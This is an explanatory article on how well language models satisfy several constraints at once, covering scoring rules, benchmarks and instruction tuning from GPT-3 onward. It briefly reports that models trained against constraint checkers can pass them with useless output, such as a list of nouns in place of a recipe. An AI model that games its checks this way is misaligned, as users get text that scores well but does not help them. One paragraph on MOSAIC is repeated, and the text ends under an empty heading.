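# How well language models follow several constraints at once, from GPT-3 to the reasoning models of 2026

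## What compound constraints are and how compliance is measured

A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, after learning from a very large body of text which pieces tend to follow which. Instruction following is its ability to give a response that meets what a request asks for. Besides a subject, users usually want a certain length, layout or tone, or want some word left out. Each explicit requirement a request places on the response, such as "exactly three paragraphs", is a constraint. Compound constraints, which some researchers call stacked constraints, are two or more constraints that must all hold in the same response.

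Models have become much better at satisfying constraints since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It is hard to say how much better, because researchers count success by several rules, and the choice of rule alone can change a model's score by more than ten points.

### Four ways to score one response

Suppose a user asks why the sea is salty, and wants the explanation in exactly three paragraphs, in 40 to 60 words, without the word "mineral". That makes four constraints: a topic, a paragraph count, a length range and a banned word. Suppose a model returns this:

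> Sure, here is the explanation:
>
> Rain is slightly acidic, and it dissolves small amounts of salt from rocks on land.
>
> Rivers carry that salt to the sea, where it collects over millions of years.
>
> The sun evaporates water from the surface but leaves the salt behind, so the sea stays salty.

The text stays on topic, avoids "mineral" and is 51 words long. But a program that counts blocks of text separated by blank lines counts four, because the opening pleasantry is a separate block.

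| | Strict (whole response) | Loose (opening line may go) |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why the sea is salty | met | met |
| Exactly three paragraphs | not met (4) | met (3) |
| 40 to 60 words | met (51) | met (46) |
| No "mineral" | met | met |
| Per-constraint rate | 75% | 100% |
| All-pass rate | 0% | 100% |

The per-constraint rate is the share of constraints satisfied across all responses. The all-pass rate is the share of responses that satisfy all their constraints, so a single response scores either 0% or 100%.

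Strict and loose scoring come from IFEval, a test introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). In strict scoring, a program checks the response as written. Loose scoring checks eight versions, the original and the seven made by deleting some combination of the first line, the last line and the asterisks that mark bold or italic type, and counts a constraint as met if any version passes. This avoids some false failures. For example, a model that has to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" may put the phrase in bold, and a plain comparison of characters would then miss it.

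The loose rule can also pass responses that should fail. If the user had asked for at most 50 words, the text about the sea would pass because its trimmed version has 46, even though the user receives all 51. The program also tests each constraint separately. With a minimum of 50 words, the whole text would pass on length and the trimmed text on paragraphs, so the response would get full marks although no version meets both constraints. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the word-count problem and offer the loose score only as a complement to the strict one. The strict score is the one that matters to someone who pastes the response straight into a form or another program.

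The two rates have simple formulas, which Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) give in *FollowBench*. Take m requests with n constraints each, and let sᵢⱼ be 1 if response i meets its constraint j, and 0 otherwise:

per-constraint rate = (1 / mn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

all-pass rate = (1 / m) · Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

The product in the lower formula is 1 only if every factor is 1, so a response that misses one constraint scores 0. The all-pass rate therefore tends to fall as constraints are added, and the half-success count (k*) is the smallest number of constraints at which it drops below 50%. When requests have different numbers of constraints, researchers often pool them. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides all criteria met by all criteria set, so a request with ten criteria counts ten times as much as a request with one.

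Papers use other names for these quantities, and sometimes use the same word for different ones. In IFEval, Zhou and colleagues call the per-constraint rate "instruction-level accuracy" and the all-pass rate "prompt-level accuracy". *FollowBench* calls them the "soft" and "hard satisfaction rate". *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) abbreviates the all-pass rate to "Acc" with the subscript "ins", so "instruction" means the whole request there but a single constraint in IFEval.

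Papers also differ in which IFEval figure they report. PaLM 2 S, the small version of a 2023 Google model, had a strict all-pass rate of 43.1% and a loose per-constraint rate of 59.1% on the same responses. For GPT-4, the gap was smaller, with rates of 76.9% and 85.4%. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports the strict all-pass rate in its main text and calls it accuracy, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four scores. That average would be 51.2% for PaLM 2 S, eight points above its strict all-pass rate. An IFEval score therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated.

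### Checks by program and checks by judge

A verifiable constraint is one that a short program can check without human or model judgement. In the example, the paragraph count, word range and banned word are verifiable, but the topic is not, because a person or model has to read the text to assess it. For constraints like this, researchers write rubric items, which are yes/no criteria in plain language, and usually have a second language model judge the response against them.

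A program gives the same verdict every time, so it is the better way to measure compliance wherever it applies, but it checks only the property it counts. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice. A list of unrelated nouns would pass that check, so a model can score highly with responses that nobody could use. According to the paper, many models write the recipe but break the constraint, whereas models trained on constraint checks tend to satisfy the constraint at the recipe's expense.

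The tests also contain errors. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that some of IFEval's prompts were flawed or ambiguous, and corrected them before running the experiments in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. Their scores therefore come from a slightly different version of IFEval than the 2023 original.

Model judges can assess qualities that programs cannot, such as tone, audience or faithfulness to a role. In preliminary experiments for *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) found that these judges coped with open-ended questions but were markedly weak at counting, calculation, text length and the presence of keywords, which programs check well. The researchers therefore used programs for whatever a rule can settle and a judge for the rest.

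Some criteria are hard for any judge, human or model, to apply. One of the easier requests in *InFoBench* is for a questionnaire that helps hotel guests write reviews, and one of its criteria is whether the result is "helpful" for that purpose. Qin and colleagues note how difficult it is to agree on what the word means. Even so, when three experts rated the same responses against each request's separate yes/no criteria and with an overall mark from 1 to 5, they agreed more on the criteria, particularly for the harder requests.

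Scores on rubric items depend partly on which model judges the responses. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, using programs to score one part of the test and rubric items to score another. Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, judged identical responses. Changing the judge moved a model's all-pass rate on the rubric part by roughly 5 to 9 points. GPT-5.5 was the strictest judge for 13 of the 14 models, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient for 12. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 between any two judges, where 1 means an identical order.

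Any two judges gave the same verdict on 94–96% of individual items, but each judge passes about 90% of items, so two judges would often agree by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). A task in this part of the test has 6.8 items on average, and one reversed verdict can turn a pass into a failure, which explains how small disagreements over items lead to differences of several points in the all-pass rate.

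Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the tasks and criteria for the rubric part, supplied the trial responses used to decide which tasks to keep, and ranked first on that part. Favouritism in the judging is unlikely to explain its rank, because the other two judges produced nearly identical rankings, but it may still have had an advantage from writing the tasks.

Judged scores are therefore useful for comparing models under the same judge, and for little else. The judge can change even when the benchmark's name does not. Jiang and colleagues used a November 2023 preview model of GPT-4 as the judge in *FollowBench*, while *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* uses the smaller GPT-4o-mini for the same benchmark, so differences between the two papers' scores may come from the judges as well as the models.

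### IFEval and the tests that followed

IFEval, which Pyatkin and colleagues call the most popular test of its kind, has 541 prompts and 25 types of verifiable constraint. The types cover keywords, the language of the response, length, layout, letter case, punctuation, fixed openings and endings, and a few unusual requests, such as repeating the request before answering it. Zhou and colleagues built each prompt by attaching one to three randomly chosen constraints to a basic task. They used a language model to find illogical combinations, which they removed, and to reword the remaining prompts. They then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

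Most IFEval prompts contain only one constraint. Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025), who extended the test to French, Japanese and Spanish in *M-IFEval*, count 305 English prompts with one constraint, 179 with two and 57 with three. That comes to 834 constraints, or about 1.5 per prompt. A model that failed every three-constraint prompt and passed all the others would still have an all-pass rate of 89%. Even a high IFEval score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model follows larger sets of constraints.

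Later tests differ in how many constraints they combine and in how they check them.

- FollowBench (October 2023) has 820 instructions with one to five constraints, which Jiang and colleagues add one at a time; programs check the closed-ended tasks and GPT-4 judges the open-ended ones.
- InFoBench (January 2024) has 500 instructions and 2,250 yes/no criteria, on average 2.7 per instruction in its easy half and 6.3 in its hard half, with GPT-4 as judge.
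- ComplexBench (July 2024), the test by Wen and colleagues, has 1,150 instructions with constraints of 19 kinds, and uses both programs and a judge.
- IFBench (July 2025), by Pyatkin and colleagues, has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each, all checked by program, and draws on 58 types that IFEval lacks.
- AdvancedIF (November 2025), by He and colleagues, pairs human-written prompts with human-written yes/no criteria for a model judge; Xu and colleagues started from 600 of its prompts for their rubric tasks, which carry from 1 to 20 items, with a median of 6.

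These counts can be misleading. In FollowBench, only 85 of the 820 instructions mix constraints of different kinds. In another 200, the "constraints" are misleading examples placed in the prompt, so level five for those instructions means four distractions rather than five requirements. ComplexBench includes requests whose parts depend on each other, such as one for a description in English if a painting shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise. Only one branch applies to any given painting, so a simple average over all the constraints would misjudge the response. Wen and colleagues therefore use the structure of the request to compute the score.

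Tests scored only by programs also combine few constraints. IFEval uses at most three and IFBench at most two, while the program-checked part of ComplexIF, the test by Xu and colleagues, uses one to three, spread over a conversation. Among these tests, most of the evidence on larger numbers of constraints comes from items scored by a judge, so it depends on the judge.

### Comparing models from different years

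No single test spans the years from GPT-3 to the models of 2026. GPT-3 came out three years before IFEval, and Zhou and colleagues tested only GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S. By 2025, top IFEval scores were close to the maximum, with GPT-5 at 95.9% in experiments by Dong and colleagues. A test hard enough to separate current models would probably leave GPT-3 close to zero, a score that would also reveal little.

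Overlapping tests allow some comparison across models and benchmarks. Dong and colleagues ran GPT-5 and the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo on the same prompts, and the older model reached 61.6%. Pyatkin and colleagues ran one set of models on both IFEval and IFBench. Xu and colleagues ran seven models on both IFBench and ComplexIF. The models ranked in largely the same order on both (a rank correlation of 0.82), but each scored only about half as high on ComplexIF.

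Such a chain preserves the order of models from one test to the next, but no fixed rate converts a score on one test into a score on another. Tülu 3 8B, an openly released model from the Allen Institute for AI, for example, scores 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Model settings can also differ within a study. In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues ran the proprietary models with thinking on and the openly available ones with thinking off where possible, so the gap between the two groups reflects the setting as well as the models.

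Thinking is text that a reasoning model generates before its final answer; in some models, users can switch it on or off. Model generations also differ greatly in their training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The 2020 version of GPT-3 was only pretrained, so it had learned to continue texts but had not been separately trained to carry out requests. Instruction tuning is supervised training on pairs of instructions and good responses. Preference training uses judgements of which of two or more responses is better. Qin and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo as an extension of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with this kind of human feedback.

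In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that scored well. With a verifiable-constraint reward, programs set the score by checking whether the response met its constraints. The score can follow either the per-constraint rate or the all-pass rate. Pyatkin and colleagues add up a reward for each constraint, so a response that meets only some of them still gets some reward, while *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026) rewards only responses that pass every check. To find out whether a model has learned more than the particular checks it trained on, researchers test it on held-out constraint types, which they kept out of training.

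## Why satisfying every constraint is much harder than satisfying each one

A model that rarely misses any given constraint can still miss at least one in most of its responses if each request contains enough constraints. A short calculation shows how quickly small error rates add up, and tests that vary the number of constraints show where real models differ from that calculation.

### The arithmetic of joint success

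Suppose a model satisfies each constraint with probability p, and that its misses are independent, so that missing one constraint makes it neither more nor less likely to miss another. It then satisfies two constraints with probability p × p, because it satisfies the second in a share p of the responses that already satisfy the first. Every further constraint multiplies the result by p again, so for k constraints:

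all-pass rate = pᵏ

If a model meets each constraint independently with probability p = 0.95, it meets all five constraints in a prompt 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time. The p needed to reach a target all-pass rate on k constraints is the k-th root of that target. A 90% all-pass rate on eight constraints requires p to be about 0.987, or one miss in 76 constraints.

| Per-constraint rate (p) | 3 constraints | 5 constraints | 8 constraints | 12 constraints | Half-success count (k*) |
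|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 43% | 28% | 7 |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 66% | 54% | 14 |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 92% | 89% | 69 |

If a model satisfies each of k constraints with probability p and misses are rare, the share of responses that satisfy all k is close to 1 − k(1 − p). If the number of constraints doubles, the miss rate must therefore halve to keep that share the same.

The formula pᵏ assumes that misses are independent. If they aren't, the all-pass rate can differ from pᵏ even when p stays the same. With p = 0.95 and five constraints, independence gives an all-pass rate of 77%. The rate is 75% if no response misses more than one constraint, and 95% if every response that misses one constraint misses all five. Clustering of misses could therefore raise the rate by up to 18 percentage points, while spreading them out could lower it by only about 2.

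The formula also treats p as fixed. A model may follow each constraint less reliably when a request contains many of them, in which case p should be the rate at that k. A single all-pass score cannot show whether p falls as k grows, whether misses cluster, or both.

### Up to twelve constraints at once

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), a single-author preprint from August, uses a test called Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE). It covers 15 models and 36 types of constraint, with one to twelve constraints per request, and programs check all the responses. One sample request asks for an essay about renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences, contains no word longer than eight characters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

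A program assembles each request by choosing constraint types at random, filling in values such as the word count, and shuffling the order. The values come from the same ranges however many constraints there are, so individual constraints are no stricter in longer lists. Another program rejects combinations it can prove impossible, such as six sentences of at least ten words each in a text of exactly 50 words.

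Averaged over the 15 models, the per-constraint rate falls steadily as the list grows, and Vasileva fits it with a simple curve:

per-constraint rate at k constraints = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

In Vasileva's fitted curve, each added constraint multiplies the average rate by 0.922. The curve was fitted to requests with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the average rates at nine to twelve with a mean error of 0.2 percentage points. It describes individual models much less well than the average, because the fitted factor ranges from 0.721 for the model whose rate falls fastest to 0.977 for the one whose rate falls slowest.

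As constraints are added, the all-pass rate falls much faster than the per-constraint rate. The all-pass rate is 70.7% with one constraint, 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve, whereas the per-constraint rate is still 40.7% with eight. Even the strongest model, GPT-5.5, meets only 80.2% of individual constraints when given eight. Its all-pass rate therefore cannot reach 90%, however its misses are distributed, because a model cannot satisfy all the constraints more often than it satisfies the average one.

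Vasileva calls the collapse a phase transition and puts the limit of reliable performance at five or six constraints. That limit fits only the best two models. The half-success count is three or lower for 12 of the 15 models, and eight are below 50% by the second constraint. A product of rates also falls smoothly, whereas a phase transition would have a threshold at which behaviour changes.

### What the pooled rates conceal

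Vasileva tested whether models tend to miss constraints together by computing φ, a correlation between two yes/no outcomes, for 601 pairs of constraints. A φ of 0 means that missing one constraint is unrelated to missing the other, and a φ of 1 means that the two are always met or missed together. The mean was 0.067, and more than half the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. Vasileva concludes that misses are nearly independent and that the rate of satisfying every constraint is approximately the product of the rates for each one.

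The pooled figures do not support that conclusion. If a model had an independent 40.7% chance of meeting each of eight constraints, it would meet all eight less than 0.1% of the time (0.407⁸). The measured rate is 5.7%, about 75 times as high.

Averaging across unequal models explains part of the gap. If one model meets 90% of constraints and another meets 10%, both with independent misses, their pooled rate is 50%. Calculating from that rate predicts that 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, of responses will satisfy all eight constraints. But the strong model satisfies all eight in 43% of its responses and the weak one almost never does, so the true average is about 21.5%.

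Raising each model's own rate to the eighth power before averaging fixes this. The table's figures are calculated this way from the rates Vasileva reports for each model.

| All-pass rate at eight constraints, CSE | |
|---|---|
| Pooled rate at eight constraints, to the eighth power | 0.08% |
| Each model's rate at eight constraints, to the eighth power, then averaged | 1.5% |
| Each model's rate at one constraint, to the eighth power, then averaged | 15% |
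| Measured | 5.7% |

If per-constraint rates stayed the same, compounding would lower the average from 70.7% at one constraint to about 15% at eight. But those rates decline as constraints are added, which would lower the average at eight to 1.5% if misses were independent. The measured rate is nearly four times that, so misses must also cluster within models.

The same result holds for a single model, without averaging across models. GPT-5.5 meets 85.8% of constraints when given six. If its success on each constraint were independent of the others, it would meet all six 40% of the time. Its half-success count is seven, so it actually meets all six at least 50% of the time.

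Differences in difficulty between constraint types cannot explain the excess by themselves, because mixing easy and hard constraints within a request lowers the all-pass rate. Suppose every request combines a constraint that a model meets 90% of the time with one that it meets 10% of the time. If misses are independent, the model meets both 9% of the time, which is below the 25% predicted from the average rate of 50%. Variation between models, however, raises the pooled all-pass rate.

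Even a weak correlation between constraints can raise the all-pass rate well above the independent figure, because eight constraints form 28 pairs. In a beta-binomial model where requests vary in difficulty just enough to give every pair a correlation of 0.067, a per-constraint rate of 40.7% yields an all-pass rate of about 0.5% at eight constraints, six times the independent figure. Vasileva also took the median correlation across models for each pair, so a model whose misses cluster strongly would barely affect the result.

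Some of the clustering has mundane causes. The most strongly correlated pairs of constraints, at around 0.5, depend on the same property of the text. For example, if the first letters of the sentences must spell a five-letter word and the response must have exactly five sentences, an extra sentence breaks both rules. Some models also left out the tags that mark the final answer, so the checkers treated their working notes as part of the response and marked many constraints as failed at once. Refusals have a similar effect, and two of the GPT models refused about half of the satisfiable requests they failed.

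Vasileva reports that, at every count up to eleven, models satisfy all constraints together more often than they would if the constraints were independent, but the size of that excess is unreliable. At one constraint it is 26 percentage points, although it has to be zero because there is nothing to multiply. This is probably because the prediction uses pass rates averaged over requests with any number of constraints, which are too low for requests with few. At eight constraints, where the overall average of 42.8% is close to the actual rate, the excess is still about 4 points.

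### Up to three constraints in tasks known to be solvable

ComplexIF, the conversational test by Xu and colleagues, covers a much narrower range than CSE but controls for whether a good response exists at all, which CSE does not. Its program-checked part has 1,245 tasks with one to three constraints, drawn from 54 of IFBench's types. Each task is a conversation with four to ten user messages, with the first constraint in the opening message and any others in later ones. Only the final response counts. The earlier replies are fixed text, so every model answers the same conversation.

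To build the tasks, Xu and colleagues had a strong model (GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6) play out each conversation and write up to eight final responses. They kept a task only if at least one response met every constraint, then trimmed the set so that a few common constraint types would not dominate it.

| Average of 14 models, ComplexIF | One constraint | Two constraints | Three constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
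| Number of tasks | 573 | 457 | 215 |
| Per-constraint rate | 33.4% | 40.1% | 37.6% |
| All-pass rate | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% |
| All-pass rate if misses were independent (approximate) | 33.4% | 17% | 6% |

As constraints are added, the per-constraint rate stays roughly flat, but the all-pass rate falls by more than half. About 61% of the successes remain after each added constraint. If the constraints were independent, only about 40% would remain, because models meet about 40% of individual constraints. Xu and colleagues made this comparison separately for each model, which avoids the averaging problem in CSE. All 14 models did better than independence predicts, on average by 3.0 points at two constraints and 6.0 points at three. The pᵏ formula therefore predicts only about half of the successes at three constraints.

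The formula also wrongly predicts that models with lower single-constraint pass rates will lose a larger share of that rate as constraints are added. If p is constant, a model that passes 40% of single-constraint tasks should keep 16% of that rate at three constraints, and one that passes 16% should keep less than 3%. The 12 Claude and open-weight models kept about a third of their single-constraint rate, whether it was near 40% or near 16%. The two Gemini models kept about half.

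Xu and colleagues attribute the excess to differences between tasks, some of which make every constraint in them hard to meet. The reasoning is the same as for strong and weak models. Suppose a model meets 70% of constraints in half of the tasks and 10% in the other half. Its average is 40%, but the easier half raises its all-pass rate to 25% at two constraints and 17% at three, compared with 16% and 6% if it met each constraint independently at the average rate.

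Task difficulty in ComplexIF does vary widely. Of 1,168 tasks that nearly all the models had answered, 36% were solved by none of the 14 models and 4% by all of them. This is weaker support than it seems, because a single very hard constraint can also make a task unsolvable, even if its other constraints are easy. The hardest type of task asks for a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order, and 12 of the models failed all 369 of their attempts at it.

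The solvability filter probably also contributes. A generator that meets each constraint 40% of the time, with independent misses, would solve 98% of single-constraint tasks within eight attempts but only 41% of three-constraint tasks. The filter therefore removes many more of the multi-constraint tasks, and those that remain are likely to have constraints that are easier to satisfy together. This makes ComplexIF a fair test of solvable requests, but its results may understate how much an extra constraint lowers the success rate when nobody has checked beforehand that the combination can be satisfied.

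The other part of ComplexIF, which uses rubric items, extends the comparison to longer lists. The average all-pass rate falls from 75.7% on tasks with at most three items to 28.3% on tasks with 15 or more, although only 24 tasks are that long. The 236 tasks with 10 to 14 items give a steadier estimate. Models met 89% of the items in these tasks, and their all-pass rate was 42%. The rate would be about 25% if misses were independent, so misses tend to occur together in the same responses. Some of this clustering may come from the scoring, because the judge model graded all of a task's judged items in one pass and its overall assessment of the response could have affected several verdicts.

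### Why the per-constraint rate falls in one test and not in the other

CSE and ComplexIF both find that misses tend to occur together, but they differ on whether each constraint becomes harder to satisfy when others are added. As the number of constraints goes from one to three, CSE's average per-constraint success rate drops from 71% to 61%, while ComplexIF's ends slightly higher than it began, so the different ranges of constraint counts they test don't explain the disagreement.

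The slight rise in ComplexIF, to 40.1% at two constraints, probably reflects which tasks are in each group, since adding a second constraint is unlikely to make the first one easier. Among tasks with more constraints, the filter favours easy combinations. Some constraints, such as answering with nothing but one of the listed options, can't be combined with others and so appear only in single-constraint tasks. If both effects raise the rate for tasks with more constraints, they could be hiding a real decline.

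CSE has the opposite weakness. Its compatibility program screens out the contradictions it can detect, but no model or person has to solve a request before it enters the test. The program rejects about 32% of combinations at four constraints and 98% at twelve, so the longest requests come from an unusual selection of types. Vasileva found that the average difficulty of the types, measured one at a time, did not change with the length of the list. The selection could still favour types that are harder to satisfy together.

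CSE's constraints also overlap. Fourteen of the 36 types govern sentences, including their number, length, order, and first and last words. When several of these apply, changing a sentence to satisfy one can easily break another. IFBench's types are strict too, but ComplexIF never combines more than three.

Measurement errors may add to CSE's decline. An audit of an earlier version with 30 constraint types traced about 10% of the recorded failures to the checkers. Some of these errors arose only when constraints were combined. For example, a sentence counter also split up the contents of a code block and counted eight sentences where the model had written five. Vasileva corrected several such faults before the final analysis. A cap on output length also cut off some reasoning models' responses, which lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to any particular constraint.

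*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) introduces two tests that keep the task the same and change only the number of constraints. ManyIFEval gives up to ten instructions for ordinary text, and StyleMBPP gives up to six for computer code. Differences between tasks therefore can't explain a drop in scores, a possibility that neither CSE nor ComplexIF fully rules out. ManyIFEval has 2,160 samples, and programs check every instruction, but they don't check whether the text carries out the task itself, so a response could pass while answering the request badly.

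Based on the available evidence, the success rate per constraint probably falls when a prompt has a long list of strict formal rules, but it is unclear whether it falls with two or three ordinary ones. In either case, multiplying a model's single-constraint score by itself is a poor way to predict how often it will satisfy every constraint. The estimate is too high where the per-constraint rate falls and too low where failures tend to occur in the same responses, and these errors don't necessarily cancel out.

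### Longer lists and conflicting constraints

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested lists of up to 20 constraints, with requirements closer to office work. Its test, MOSAIC, has 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, product reviews, help pages and internal memos, and draws on 21 constraints such as short paragraphs, given keywords or a consistent tone. Scores fluctuated without a clear trend between seven and 15 constraints, but with more than 15, compliance dropped distinctly for nearly all the models tested.

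The figure that drops is the average share of constraints met per response, according to the formula Purpura and colleagues give, although they present it as an estimate of how many responses comply perfectly. The scoring is also lenient, because it counts a constraint as met if the response gets at least half marks on it. With 16 or more constraints, the share of responses that satisfy all of them could therefore be far lower than the published curve, and it could have started falling with far fewer constraints.

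MOSAIC also provides evidence that some constraints conflict. Purpura and colleagues found a trade-off in nearly all the models between using given keywords and reaching a specified readability level. The correlation between meeting the two was −0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.32 for Mixtral. Qwen3 8B had a different, stronger conflict (−0.53) between formatting the text as JSON and starting the content with a marker.

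The correlation between meeting the two constraints was −0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.32 for Mixtral. Qwen3 8B had its own, stronger conflict (−0.53) between returning the text in JSON, a structured data format, and placing a marker at the start of the content.

Vasileva found almost no negative correlations in CSE, but this is compatible with the MOSAIC result because CSE screens out many conflicting pairs before testing, whereas MOSAIC draws freely from a small pool. When lists are drawn at random from 21 constraints, any given pair appears in 7% of lists of six, 57% of lists of 16 and 90% of lists of 20. A long list is therefore almost certain to contain conflicts that a short one usually avoids, which could make performance drop on long lists even if the number of constraints did no harm in itself.

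A constraint's position in the list may also affect whether a model follows it. Purpura and colleagues found that the Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early constraints more reliably than late ones. But only long lists have a sixteenth or twentieth position, so the same pattern would appear if models did worse on every constraint in a long list. Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on later constraints, which list length cannot explain. In CSE, Vasileva shuffled the order and compared positions within lists of equal length, and found that position accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in pass rates.

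## GPT-3 and what instruction tuning changed

The original GPT-3 often failed to respond to requests, let alone meet their constraints, because OpenAI had trained it only to continue text. Instruction tuning largely solved that problem. The tuned models of 2022 and 2023 came close to the length and form that users wanted, but they often missed exact counts and positions.

### Why GPT-3 continued the request

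In the kind of text GPT-3 learned from, the line "Write exactly 50 words about the sea" might be followed by another worksheet exercise, or by a student's complaint about the homework in a forum post. A 50-word description is only one of many plausible continuations, and nothing in pretraining marks it as the right one.

In *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022), Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the example of a user asking GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The model might instead write more requests of the same kind, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old. That is a good continuation if the prompt is treated as part of a list of requests.

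In early tests, untuned models did badly even on trivial requests. *The Turking Test* (2020) asked a model to write a particular word from a given sentence, such as the fourth. It was right 2.0% of the time, while always answering "the" would have scored 6.4%. In two tasks that involved listing nouns, 10% and 30% of the outputs were repeated copies of the instruction or of the text supplied with it.

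*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) tested the largest GPT-3 on 119 language tasks, with 100 cases each and no worked examples in the prompt. It scored the outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an output matches the words and word order of a reference answer. GPT-3 scored 6.8 out of 100. The model usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop.

That score probably understates what GPT-3 could do. T5-LM, a much smaller model that also had no instruction tuning, scored 25.7 on the same tasks. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-3 without a preset text at which to cut off the output, so a correct answer followed by a page of unrelated text would have scored poorly. Failing to stop is still a failure for a user who wants exactly 50 words. Human raters also found GPT-3 largely unable to respond to 252 newly written, more everyday requests, such as emails and social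 media posts. Neither test counted constraints, so neither result can be compared with an IFEval score.

Newer models have the same weakness before tuning. *BLEUBERI* (2025) reports that a base model often failed to follow instructions but did follow them after further training.

### What few-shot prompts could do

Users could partly work around the problem with a few-shot prompt, which places several requests with good responses before the real request. This does not change the model, but it makes another response in the same pattern the most probable continuation. After three 50-word descriptions of a mountain, a desert and a forest, GPT-3 would be likely to describe the sea in about 50 words. However, it would be copying the pattern more than following the requested length, so if the last request asked for 80 words, the output would still tend towards 50.

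GPT-3 could hardly follow instructions, but it continued patterns well enough for Wang and colleagues to generate 52,445 instructions with it for a training set. They started from 175 tasks written by hand. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight task instructions, usually a mix of human-written and generated ones, and had it add more to the list. They then prompted it with worked examples to get inputs and responses for each new instruction.

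*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned on example responses and human preferences. Raters preferred its outputs to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. An even match would be 50%, so the few-shot prompt closed about two-fifths of the gap. Someone also had to write suitable examples for each kind of task, which defeats much of the purpose of giving an instruction.

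### How instruction tuning works

For each pair of a request and a good response in the instruction-tuning data, the training program joins the two into one text and calculates how probable the model finds each token of the response, a token being a word or part of a word. It then adjusts the model to make those tokens more probable. The quantity it reduces is the loss, which *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* defines for n pairs of a request xᵢ and a response yᵢ as:

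loss = −(1 / n) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the request and the tokens before it, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens:

log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) = Σⱼ log p(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ, yᵢ₁, …, yᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)

Instruction tuning uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but on different text. The model is trained to predict only the response, with the request as context. Wang and colleagues did this by giving the prompt a weight of zero in the loss. They also varied the layout, sometimes putting "Task:" before the instruction or "Output:" after it, so that the model would not depend on one format.

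Suppose a training request is "Describe the sea in exactly four words" and the response is "cold, grey and restless". Training makes each of the four words more probable, and it also makes the model more likely to stop after the fourth. Over many such pairs with different numbers, the model can learn that the number in the request predicts where the response ends. But if the person writing the response had used five words, training would have made the fifth word more probable too, because the loss has no term for whether the response meets the constraint. The model therefore learns to satisfy constraints only as far as the example responses do.

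Training penalizes a model only slightly for being inexact, even when the examples are flawless. Suppose a model asked for 50 words is equally likely to stop after 48, 49, 50, 51 or 52. On a training response of exactly 50 words, its uncertainty about where to stop adds log 5, or about 1.6, to the loss. If predicting each word adds 2 on average, the words add 100 in total, so the uncertainty about the ending accounts for less than 2% of the loss. Yet the model's own responses are exactly 50 words long only one time in five.

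### What the training data contained

The data that Wang and colleagues generated suited general requests much better than precise ones. The average response was 18.9 words long, so a model trained on the data could learn little about writing to a limit of several hundred words. One of the researchers checked 200 examples by hand and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the responses were correct and acceptable. Many of the other responses were partly correct or at least in the right format, so they were still useful for teaching a model to answer a request instead of continuing it.

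Tuning GPT-3 on this set raised its ROUGE-L score on the 119 tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, nearly level with the 40.8 of text-davinci-001, an early InstructGPT model. Much of that gain must have come from learning to give an answer and stop, since GPT-3 generated the training data itself and so could not have gained new knowledge from it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly says that InstructGPT's extra training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach through prompts, since that training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining.

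The kind of request in the tuning data also matters. FLAN, a 2021 collection, added written instructions to existing datasets for language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues compared a GPT-3 tuned on FLAN with one tuned on responses that hired contractors had written to their own prompts and to prompts from OpenAI customers. On customers' prompts, raters preferred the FLAN version 29.8% of the time. In a sample of these prompts, 45.6% were requests to generate text and 3.5% were requests to classify something, whereas academic datasets lean towards tasks with short, fixed answers. An example whose correct response is a single label can't teach a model about paragraphs, tone or word limits.

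### Lengths that were close but seldom exact

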